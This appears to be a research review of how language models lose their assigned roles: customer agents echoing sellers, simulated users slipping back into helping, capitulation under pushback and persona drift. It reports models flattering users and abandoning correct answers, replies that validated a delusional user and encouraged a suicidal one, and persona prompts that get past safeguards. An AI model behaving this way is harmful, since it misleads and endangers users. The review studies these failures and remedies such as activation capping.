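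In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a customer bargaining with a hotel agent played by GPT-5. The hotel offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. The customer accepted the lower price and gave the name John Smith, and the hotel confirmed the booking. Instead of just thanking the hotel, the customer repeated the confirmation back to it, addressed the message to "Mr. Smith" and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

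That slip came after the deal and didn't affect its terms. In another conversation, the hotel offered late checkout for an extra $20, which brought the price to $160 a night. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered "I've saved that offer for you", summarised the booking and asked if it could help with anything else. The hotel booked the room. In the paper's sample instructions, the customer gains a point for each dollar below $150, loses a point for each dollar above it, and gains 3 points for late checkout. If those instructions applied here, the room was worth 10 points at $140 without late checkout, and −10 + 3 = −7 points at $160 with it.

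Echoing doesn't always hurt the customer. In one negotiation, a car dealer asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer answered as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing leads to worse deals, but they don't compare the value of deals with and without it.

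About 93% of all runs ended in a completed deal or consultation, so a developer who counted only completions would miss the echoing. Because GPT-4o judged only the completed conversations, the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail.

GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 91.1% of the time. The paper reports that people reviewed 150 conversations, but its percentages fit a sample of 90. On a shared sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 41% and GPT-4.1 in 46%, so the exact rates depend a good deal on the judge.

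### Who echoes, and when

Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. The rates for low, medium and high reasoning effort were 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%. Clearer instructions helped some models a little. The strictest version told the customer that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in about two thirds of its conversations even then.

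Models playing customers echoed more often than models playing sellers in all three sales settings, perhaps because training gives models much more practice at serving customers than at being customers. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of models. The team tested many models as customers but only GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as sellers, and it describes these three as seldom echoing.

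Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as a conversation went on. The paper suggests that models lose track of their instructions as the history grows. However, most deals took fewer than ten turns, so turn eight is also about when the two sides confirm the booking. By then the customer has little left to negotiate, and the hotel has just sent a polite closing message that the customer can copy. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, they started around turns three and four, which conversation length alone doesn't explain.

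### What the reasoning shows

Shekkizhar and colleagues also read the reasoning some models wrote before replying. They concluded that models often infer their role from the conversation instead of following their instructions, and rarely check whether a sentence sounds like something the other party would say.

Their example of a model inferring its role is weak. In a supply negotiation, the seller said it had no details on some battery cells. The customer, played by OpenAI's o3, then replied "we can meet your requirements" and offered 100,000 cells for $320,000. But the published reasoning is about steel tubing and other parts, so it probably belongs to another point in the negotiation. It also includes the words "As a customer agent" and a plan to ask for quotes, so the model had its role right at that moment.

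After the hotel confirmed a booking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the customer, wrote in its reasoning that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". "The user" appears to mean the hotel agent, whose messages are labeled "user". In the same passage, the model wrote that the offer was "safely tucked away in my system". The paper interprets this as a sign that the customer thinks it is handling the booking, but customer agents had a tool for storing offers, so the remark may be literally true.

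Another possibility is that the customer agent, whose instructions say it is booking "on behalf of a human", mistakes the hotel's messages for messages from that human. "I've saved that offer for you" would then be what a good booking assistant would say. The strictest instructions don't rule this out, because they say that the customer is booking "for yourself" but keep the later line about booking for a human. This can't explain every case, since a booking assistant wouldn't welcome its own client to the hotel.

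### Making the agent state its role

The most effective remedy required each agent to write a short description of its role before its message, in a separate field. The software passed on only the message. With this format, GPT and Claude Sonnet models echoed in about 9% of conversations. Once a model has described itself as a customer, it is more likely to continue as one. Technical faults prevented the team from testing the Gemini models this way. Comparing the 9% with the averages for all models would therefore be misleading, because those averages include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest echoing rate.

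Repeating the role instruction in the dialogue history didn't work. Every few turns, the software added the instruction to the agent's own last message. The agents then copied it into their replies, much as models carry over other features of earlier answers. One agent playing a customer told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked if it needed anything else, and then announced that it was a customer agent.

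### Training a model on the user's turns

Developers can train a model specifically to act as a user, rather than instructing an assistant to do so. Naous and colleagues trained their user models on hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT conversations.

A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples. In the first, the model sees only a short description of what the user wants and must write the opening message. In the next two, it also sees the conversation so far. In the last, it must produce a special token that ends the conversation. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in general terms because a model given every detail can repeat those details.

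To test whether a model stays in the user's role, the researchers had it simulate a user asking a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The model failed if it named one or two of the options. In a separate test, the assistant admitted it didn't know the answer and suggested a different activity, which the model was supposed to decline.

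| Simulated user | Didn't answer its own question | Kept to its request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| User model, 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.7% |

In 61% of the conversations, GPT-4o switched from seeker to provider as soon as its partner asked it for information. The measure is a little strict, since a real user might reply "Is it beast?" without forgetting that they were the seeker. The test has no human results for comparison.

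Prompted assistants also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false endings, GPT-4o scored 1.4 and the 8-billion-parameter user model scored 63.5.

The paper's claim that better assistants make worse simulators is more general than its results support. The larger of the two prompted Llama models beat the smaller one on three of the six measures, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three, though some of these differences are tiny. However, the larger model in both pairs did worse on the test of staying in the user's role.

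An assistant's measured performance depends on which model simulates the user. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks in which the user revealed details over several turns. It scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o prompted to play the user and 57.4% with the trained user model. They conclude that prompted simulators make assistants look better than they are.

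Some of this drop probably comes from differences in what the assistant had to do. The user model revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. The user model also added its own demands much more often (43.8% against 1.1%), such as requiring a function to be called "rabbit". Real users forget details and add demands too, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so as often as this model. The 17-point drop therefore can't be attributed entirely to a failure to understand natural messages.

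### A direction for the user's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's role inside an assistant model. They used Qwen 3.5 9B and 720 real chatbot conversations on 24 kinds of topic. The model wrote two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. The team recorded the activations at the start of each reflection and took the average difference:

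$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\bigl(h_{\text{user}}(d) - h_{\text{assistant}}(d)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the set of conversations, $|D|$ is its size, and $h_{\text{user}}(d)$ and $h_{\text{assistant}}(d)$ are the activations for the two reflections on conversation $d$. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out.

Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers. If one conversation gives (3, 1) for the user and (1, 2) for the assistant, the difference is (2, −1). If another gives (4, 5) and (2, 4), the difference is (2, 1). The user role vector is the average of these differences, (2, 0), which keeps the part that both conversations share.

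To steer the model, the team added the vector to the activations in one layer while the model wrote:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the added part is 30% as long as the original activation.

Steering changed the model's style. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a long sentence about reviewing the instruction manual and organising the parts. With steering, it wrote, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", and asked for guidance. Steering in the most responsive layers raised the score for how much a request resembled a real user's by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. At layer 11, the score rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

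The model also became more likely to give up, but no better at judging when to do so. The researchers showed it real conversations in which the user had left after the eighth turn and asked after each turn whether the user would leave. The share of conversations in which it predicted a departure rose from 48% to 67%. It picked the right turn in 4% to 6% of cases at every steering strength, while a random choice among eight turns would be right 12.5% of the time. Without steering, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored below chance, at 4% and 11%.

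### Students who are too confused

In a test with maths tutoring, the model played a struggling student, and a judge compared its conversations with those of real students. Steering raised the overall similarity score from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and almost all of the gain came from writing style. A prompt that described the particular student and the length of their messages helped much more, raising the score to 3.50 without steering. The same kind of prompt raised GPT 5.4's score from 2.75 to 3.59.

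The table shows how often the students' messages contained four signs of difficulty.

| Sign of difficulty | Real students | No steering | Strong steering (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Strong steering brought the simulated students' misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it made them doubt themselves too much and make too many mistakes. According to the paper, steering exaggerates behaviour by 17.9 percentage points on average. That figure appears to be the average gap between the steered and real students in the table, and half of it comes from clarifying questions, which were just as excessive without steering.

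Steering also made the students more alike. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, strong steering lowered the similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. The vector represents an average user, so steering towards it can override the differences between users.

Jeong and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the user's direction without steering. Simulated students whose activations pointed further that way resembled real students more, though the correlation was only moderate (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for reply length). In conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the activations moved away from the user's direction as the conversation went on, whether the prompt gave only a goal or a full description of the user.

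This measure is an imperfect gauge of realism. Detailed instructions on how a user writes lowered it slightly, although similar instructions made the simulated students more realistic. The vector also points away from most of the traits the team linked to assistants, such as being cooperative and accommodating. The overlap is small, but it fits the idea that the assistant's default persona competes with the assigned role.

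### Labels, training or feedback

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) offers three possible explanations for echoing: role labels that don't match an agent's point of view, training that makes models act as helpful assistants, or a feedback loop in which each agent's slips encourage more slips from the other. (This is Guy Laban; Philippe Laban led the work on sharded conversations.)

The researchers tested the labels directly in simulated conversations between a responder and a client with an invented personality and problem. If both agents are given the same transcript with the same labels, at least one receives its own earlier messages under its partner's label. Their method, egocentric context projection, stores the conversation with neutral speaker names and relabels it for each agent. An agent's own messages are labeled "SELF" and the other agent's are labeled "PARTNER", while the words and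 their order stay the same.

The table shows how often human reviewers found echoing with the shared transcript.

| Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

The reviewers found no echoing in any of the nine pairings when the histories were relabelled. A model-based judge flagged 3% to 24% of those conversations, but the reviewers rejected every case. The paper is inconsistent about whether they read all of the relabelled conversations or only the flagged ones. If they read only the flagged ones, they could have missed some echoing, since the judge also overlooked cases in the other condition, but the drop is still far too large to dismiss.

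Mismatched labels can therefore cause echoing, but they can't explain all of it. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues used for their reminders finds an agent's own last message by looking for the label "assistant", so their agents apparently already had histories labelled from their own point of view, and many still echoed. The tasks also differed. Luo and Laban told the responder to chat like an ordinary person and not give structured advice, so their client had less expert behaviour to copy than a customer talking to a hotel agent.

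Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift, the gradual departure from an assigned character. To measure it, the researchers asked the client about its values, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(E_0, E_t)$$

where $E_0$ stands for the answer before the conversation and $E_t$ for the answer at turn $t$. Two answers with the same meaning should give a drift close to 0. Relabelling lowered the average by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. For DeepSeek's answers about motivation, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

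The evidence on training is less direct. Naous and colleagues showed that a model trained on users' messages keeps to the user's role much better than most prompted assistants, and Jeong and colleagues found that the user's direction opposes many assistant traits. Both results fit the idea that assistant training makes a model slip back into helping, but neither study gave the same model different amounts of assistant training and measured echoing. BlenderBot also took on its partner's identity after training on role-play in which neither party was an assistant, so a model can make this mistake without a habit of helping. GPT-5 is an assistant but rarely echoed, so the details of the training must matter.

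None of these studies tested the feedback loop on its own. The published conversations show partners playing along, as when the car dealer accepted the customer's offer to include the camera. In Jeong and colleagues' long conversations, however, the assistant's messages came from a fixed transcript, so the assistant couldn't react to what the simulated user wrote. The model's activations still moved away from the user's direction, so at least this change doesn't need a partner who plays along.

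## How pushback and long conversations weaken the assistant's role

A model can also stop keeping to the assistant role it was trained for. When a user rejects an answer, the model may give up a claim it had good reason to keep. Its manner may also change over a conversation without any disagreement, which is called persona drift.

### Six ways to challenge an answer

A user who writes "That's completely false" claims to know the facts, whether or not they do. The user and the assistant then disagree about which of them is the provider of information. Alnasser and colleagues sorted such objections into six types.

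| Type of challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with what experts accept | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
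| Accountability | The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

The team used 210 questions from seven fields, including health, law and history, split equally between requests for facts, explanations and advice. Each of 14 models answered every question once. The team then challenged that answer in every suitable way, at three levels of force, which produced 32,340 replies. A language model labelled each reply by what happened to the claim, whom the reply treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

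When users doubted a claim, the models kept it in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But they apologised to the user, praised them or agreed with them in 85% of replies, and openly resisted in only 2.3%. An apology did not reliably mean that a model had given up its claim, since models kept it in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one. After a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model wrote, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989," and apologised for the error.

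*Who Flips?* (2026) tested how models respond to counterarguments. Phrases such as "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" were about six times as common in replies where the model changed its answer as in replies where it kept it.

Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 6% of replies about facts, 28% of replies about advice and 57% of replies about health advice. Responses varied more between models than between tasks. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen 2.5 7B dropped its claim in only about 2% of replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claims about as rarely as some of the small models.

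The exact shares are uncertain because the labelling model matched human annotators only 45% of the time, even where two of them agreed on what had happened to a claim. It matched them 85% of the time when the only options were keeping the claim, even in softened form, and giving it up.

### Correction or deference

A change of answer should be judged by the reason for it, since a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on persistence but be useless whenever it was wrong. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK. The user calls this completely false without giving a reason, and the model simply defers, apologising and changing its answer to Edinburgh.

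In another, a user had migraines three or four times a week, and the model suggested common painkillers. When told that this advice could cause real harm, the model agreed and said that migraines that frequent need professional evaluation. This correction was justified because the new answer took into account the frequency of the migraines, which the first had neglected. A change is also justified when the user is the one who knows the facts. If the technician says that the second bottle held methanol, the assistant should correct the list without asking for proof.

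An objection without a reason is some evidence that an answer is wrong, since people presumably object more often to wrong answers. About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were right, which is odds of 24 to 1. If users object five times as often to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection lowers the odds to 24 to 5, which still leaves an 83% chance that the answer is right. The model should check its answer but should not reverse it because of the objection alone. In this experiment the objections were not evidence of an error, because the team challenged right and wrong answers alike.

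Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of an objection from changes that would have happened anyway. They replayed a question and the model's answer, then asked the model to answer again, both with and without one line of pushback before the request. They measured the effect of the pushback as the difference in how often the answer changed. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, a model's susceptibility to one kind of pushback barely predicted its susceptibility to the other.

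The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers already varied from run to run than on questions where they never did. A model whose answers vary may be right to give more weight to another opinion, and the moral questions had no agreed answers, so these figures measure changes in answers rather than errors. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change is either right or wrong. On these, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Measuring only how often answers change makes these two behaviors look equally bad.

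### How many right answers survive

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback turned 42% of a small Qwen model's and 43% of a small Llama model's right answers into wrong ones. It corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers, respectively. At these rates, pushback lowers accuracy for any model that starts out right more than about a quarter of the time.

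The follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), tested eight models and found that this imbalance shrinks as models get larger. By 7 or 8 billion parameters the two rates were about equal, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Even at equal rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of a model that is right more often than wrong. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and pushback reverses a fifth of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, it loses 18 right answers and gains 2.

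Users may also keep objecting. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) challenged models over six turns. With the most damaging of three prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths problems fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. It therefore lost at least 38% of its right answers, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. GPT-4o fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on a general knowledge test, losing at least 6% of its right answers. The two models took different tests, so the gap between them doesn't only reflect how susceptible each is to pressure. In a control comparison, accuracy changed by only 0.2% to 2.8% across turns, which suggests that the pressure caused the larger drops.

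Models that reason before answering seem to resist pushback better. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine such models were more consistent than GPT-4o, and most averaged 95% to 99% accuracy over the rounds of pressure. But the user's wording also matters. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept only 57% to 69% of its correct answers, depending on how the user prompted it to repair them.

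### Drift within eight rounds

A chatbot can drift from its assigned persona even when no one objects to its replies. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model different instructions, such as replying in French or sounding very happy, and had them talk to each other. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the reply by program, for example by how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less within eight rounds and gradually took up its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

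The proposed cause was fading attention to the original instructions. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$, and the instructions take up the first $m$ tokens, their share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Text length alone doesn't explain the decline in the instruction's share of attention. The measured share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If every token got equal attention, the share would fall smoothly as the text grew, whoever was writing. A 50-token instruction would get 10% of the total in a text of 500 tokens and 5% in a text of 1,000.

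Li and colleagues call this a co-occurrence rather than proof. They also measured attention in a 7-billion-parameter model but drift in larger ones. A method that boosts attention to the instructions gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### A direction for the assistant

Most users give a chatbot no persona at all, and it falls back on the helpful character that its training produced. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked whether a model can drift from this default too. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions. They kept the answers that really expressed the character and averaged the activations for each one. The axis is the difference between the default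 assistant and the average character:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model behaves normally, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for character $r$, and $R$ is the number of character averages. This vector compares the assistant with many characters, whereas the user role vector compares the two sides of a conversation. It nearly matches the main direction in which the characters differ, which has reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace.

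The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with three other models taking turns as the user. The models stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in ones resembling therapy. They moved most after messages that pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for a particular literary voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them within the assistant's range.

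A model that leaves the assistant's range is more likely to behave badly, though it doesn't always do so. The researchers gave models a character on the first turn and asked a harmful question on the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

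In one case study of this effect, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user's messages were suicidal and encouraged the wish behind them.

### Limiting the movement

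The remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how far the activations point towards the assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

$\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position of activation $h$ along the axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of $7 - 5$ and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the position to 5. The activation can therefore vary as long as it stays on the assistant's side of the minimum.

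With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the persona prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. In the replayed case studies, the capped models suggested that the user seek out other people.

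Capping probably degrades performance more than reported, because Lu and colleagues chose its settings using the same tests they used to measure the loss. None of those tests measures how well a model writes fiction. Requests for a literary voice are among the messages that move a model along the axis, and a novelist may want the movement that capping prevents. The method also requires access to activations, and the team tried it on only two models, neither at the frontier.

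### How one model pulls another

When two chatbots talk to each other, each can change the other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic.

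When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began alike but ended in a region typical of that model, called an attractor state. These states also appeared when both copies had the neutral role of discussant and when the researchers repeated selected debates three times, so neither the opposed roles nor chance produced them.

Next, different models debated each other. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the models' final messages when each debates itself, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ their final messages when they debate each other. The contraction is

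$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B \rVert}$$

If the distance shrinks from 10 to 8, $C$ is 0.2, or 20%. Across 17 pairs, $C$ averaged 23.6%, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart than they started.

Some of this closeness would arise even if neither model changed its manner, because two agents in one debate answer the same points, while $s_A$ and $s_B$ come from separate debates that may have taken different turns. The style ratings are therefore useful additional evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when debating it than when debating themselves. Haiku moved least towards its partners, covering on average 27% of the distance to their usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano covered 67%.

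The models also moved sideways, by 73% to 89% of that distance, so a debate does more than average two styles. Opinions also didn't reliably converge. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they had, while Grok held its position.

### When and how to remind a model

Developers who can't edit activations can repeat the instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of repeating them with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day over 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms in those turns from 0 to 54.

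The reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its persona or the full persona again. It came either at three fixed points or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones item by item and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed. Each condition had 200 conversations. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell after the second rating than it did with no reminder.

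| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the models of their persona when they drifted had no reliable overall advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule. It also typically took four or five reminders instead of three, because the models drifted so often. Leins and colleagues point out that such a system can react only after the model has drifted from its persona.

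The 87% figure should be treated with some caution because the separate model saw the items the judges used to score the student, so its instructions were aimed at the test. A student who mentions more symptoms on request will score higher but may not be a more convincing person. The scores may also have fallen partly because the conversation moved on. Someone who has already described losing their homework can change the subject without having changed character.

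### Length, subject or partner

Studies that only follow a conversation from start to finish can't separate these causes, because they all change together as the turns accumulate. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by giving models either text from real coding sessions or meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns. They then asked an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session.

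After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they sounded like the usual assistant. The drift was already present at the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily. Shuffled text and text from an unrelated session had similar effects, so the drift depended on the content but not on that session's particular story. Inserting one exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it how to answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, even with the long history still in place. Results with placebo exchanges suggest that much of the recovery came from the interruption itself.

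This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause the drift, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. The inputs were about 30,000 characters long, which is short for a session of 9,643 steps. If every snapshot was that size, the later ones were the same length as the early ones, so a flat result across them is unsurprising.

The subject of a conversation clearly affects the model in Lu and colleagues' study, where therapy and coding conversations had the same limit on turns. The wording of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. That suggests a model reacts mostly to what it has just read. In one conversation, ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back into the assistant's range after a prompt had pushed it out. But the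 latest message depends on the earlier turns, so those turns may still affect the model by shaping what the user writes.

Models also differ in how quickly they react to emotional users. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Gemma model entered a theatrical, immersive mode at once, whereas a small Llama model drifted into it over several turns.

The mixed debates are the best test of the partner's influence, because Ko and Geiping changed the partner while keeping the topics, roles and number of turns the same. The partner clearly affected where a model ended up. But a model can drift even when its partner has no strong character of its own. Li and colleagues removed the partner's instruction and concluded that it hadn't caused the model to drift from its own instruction.

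In the therapy conversations, the users who talked about their feelings also sounded distressed, so the effect of the topic can't be separated from the effect of the user's emotional state. Testing the model with a calm user who asks how grief affects sleep and a desperate user who asks for help with a spreadsheet would show whether the topic or the distress weakens the assistant's role.
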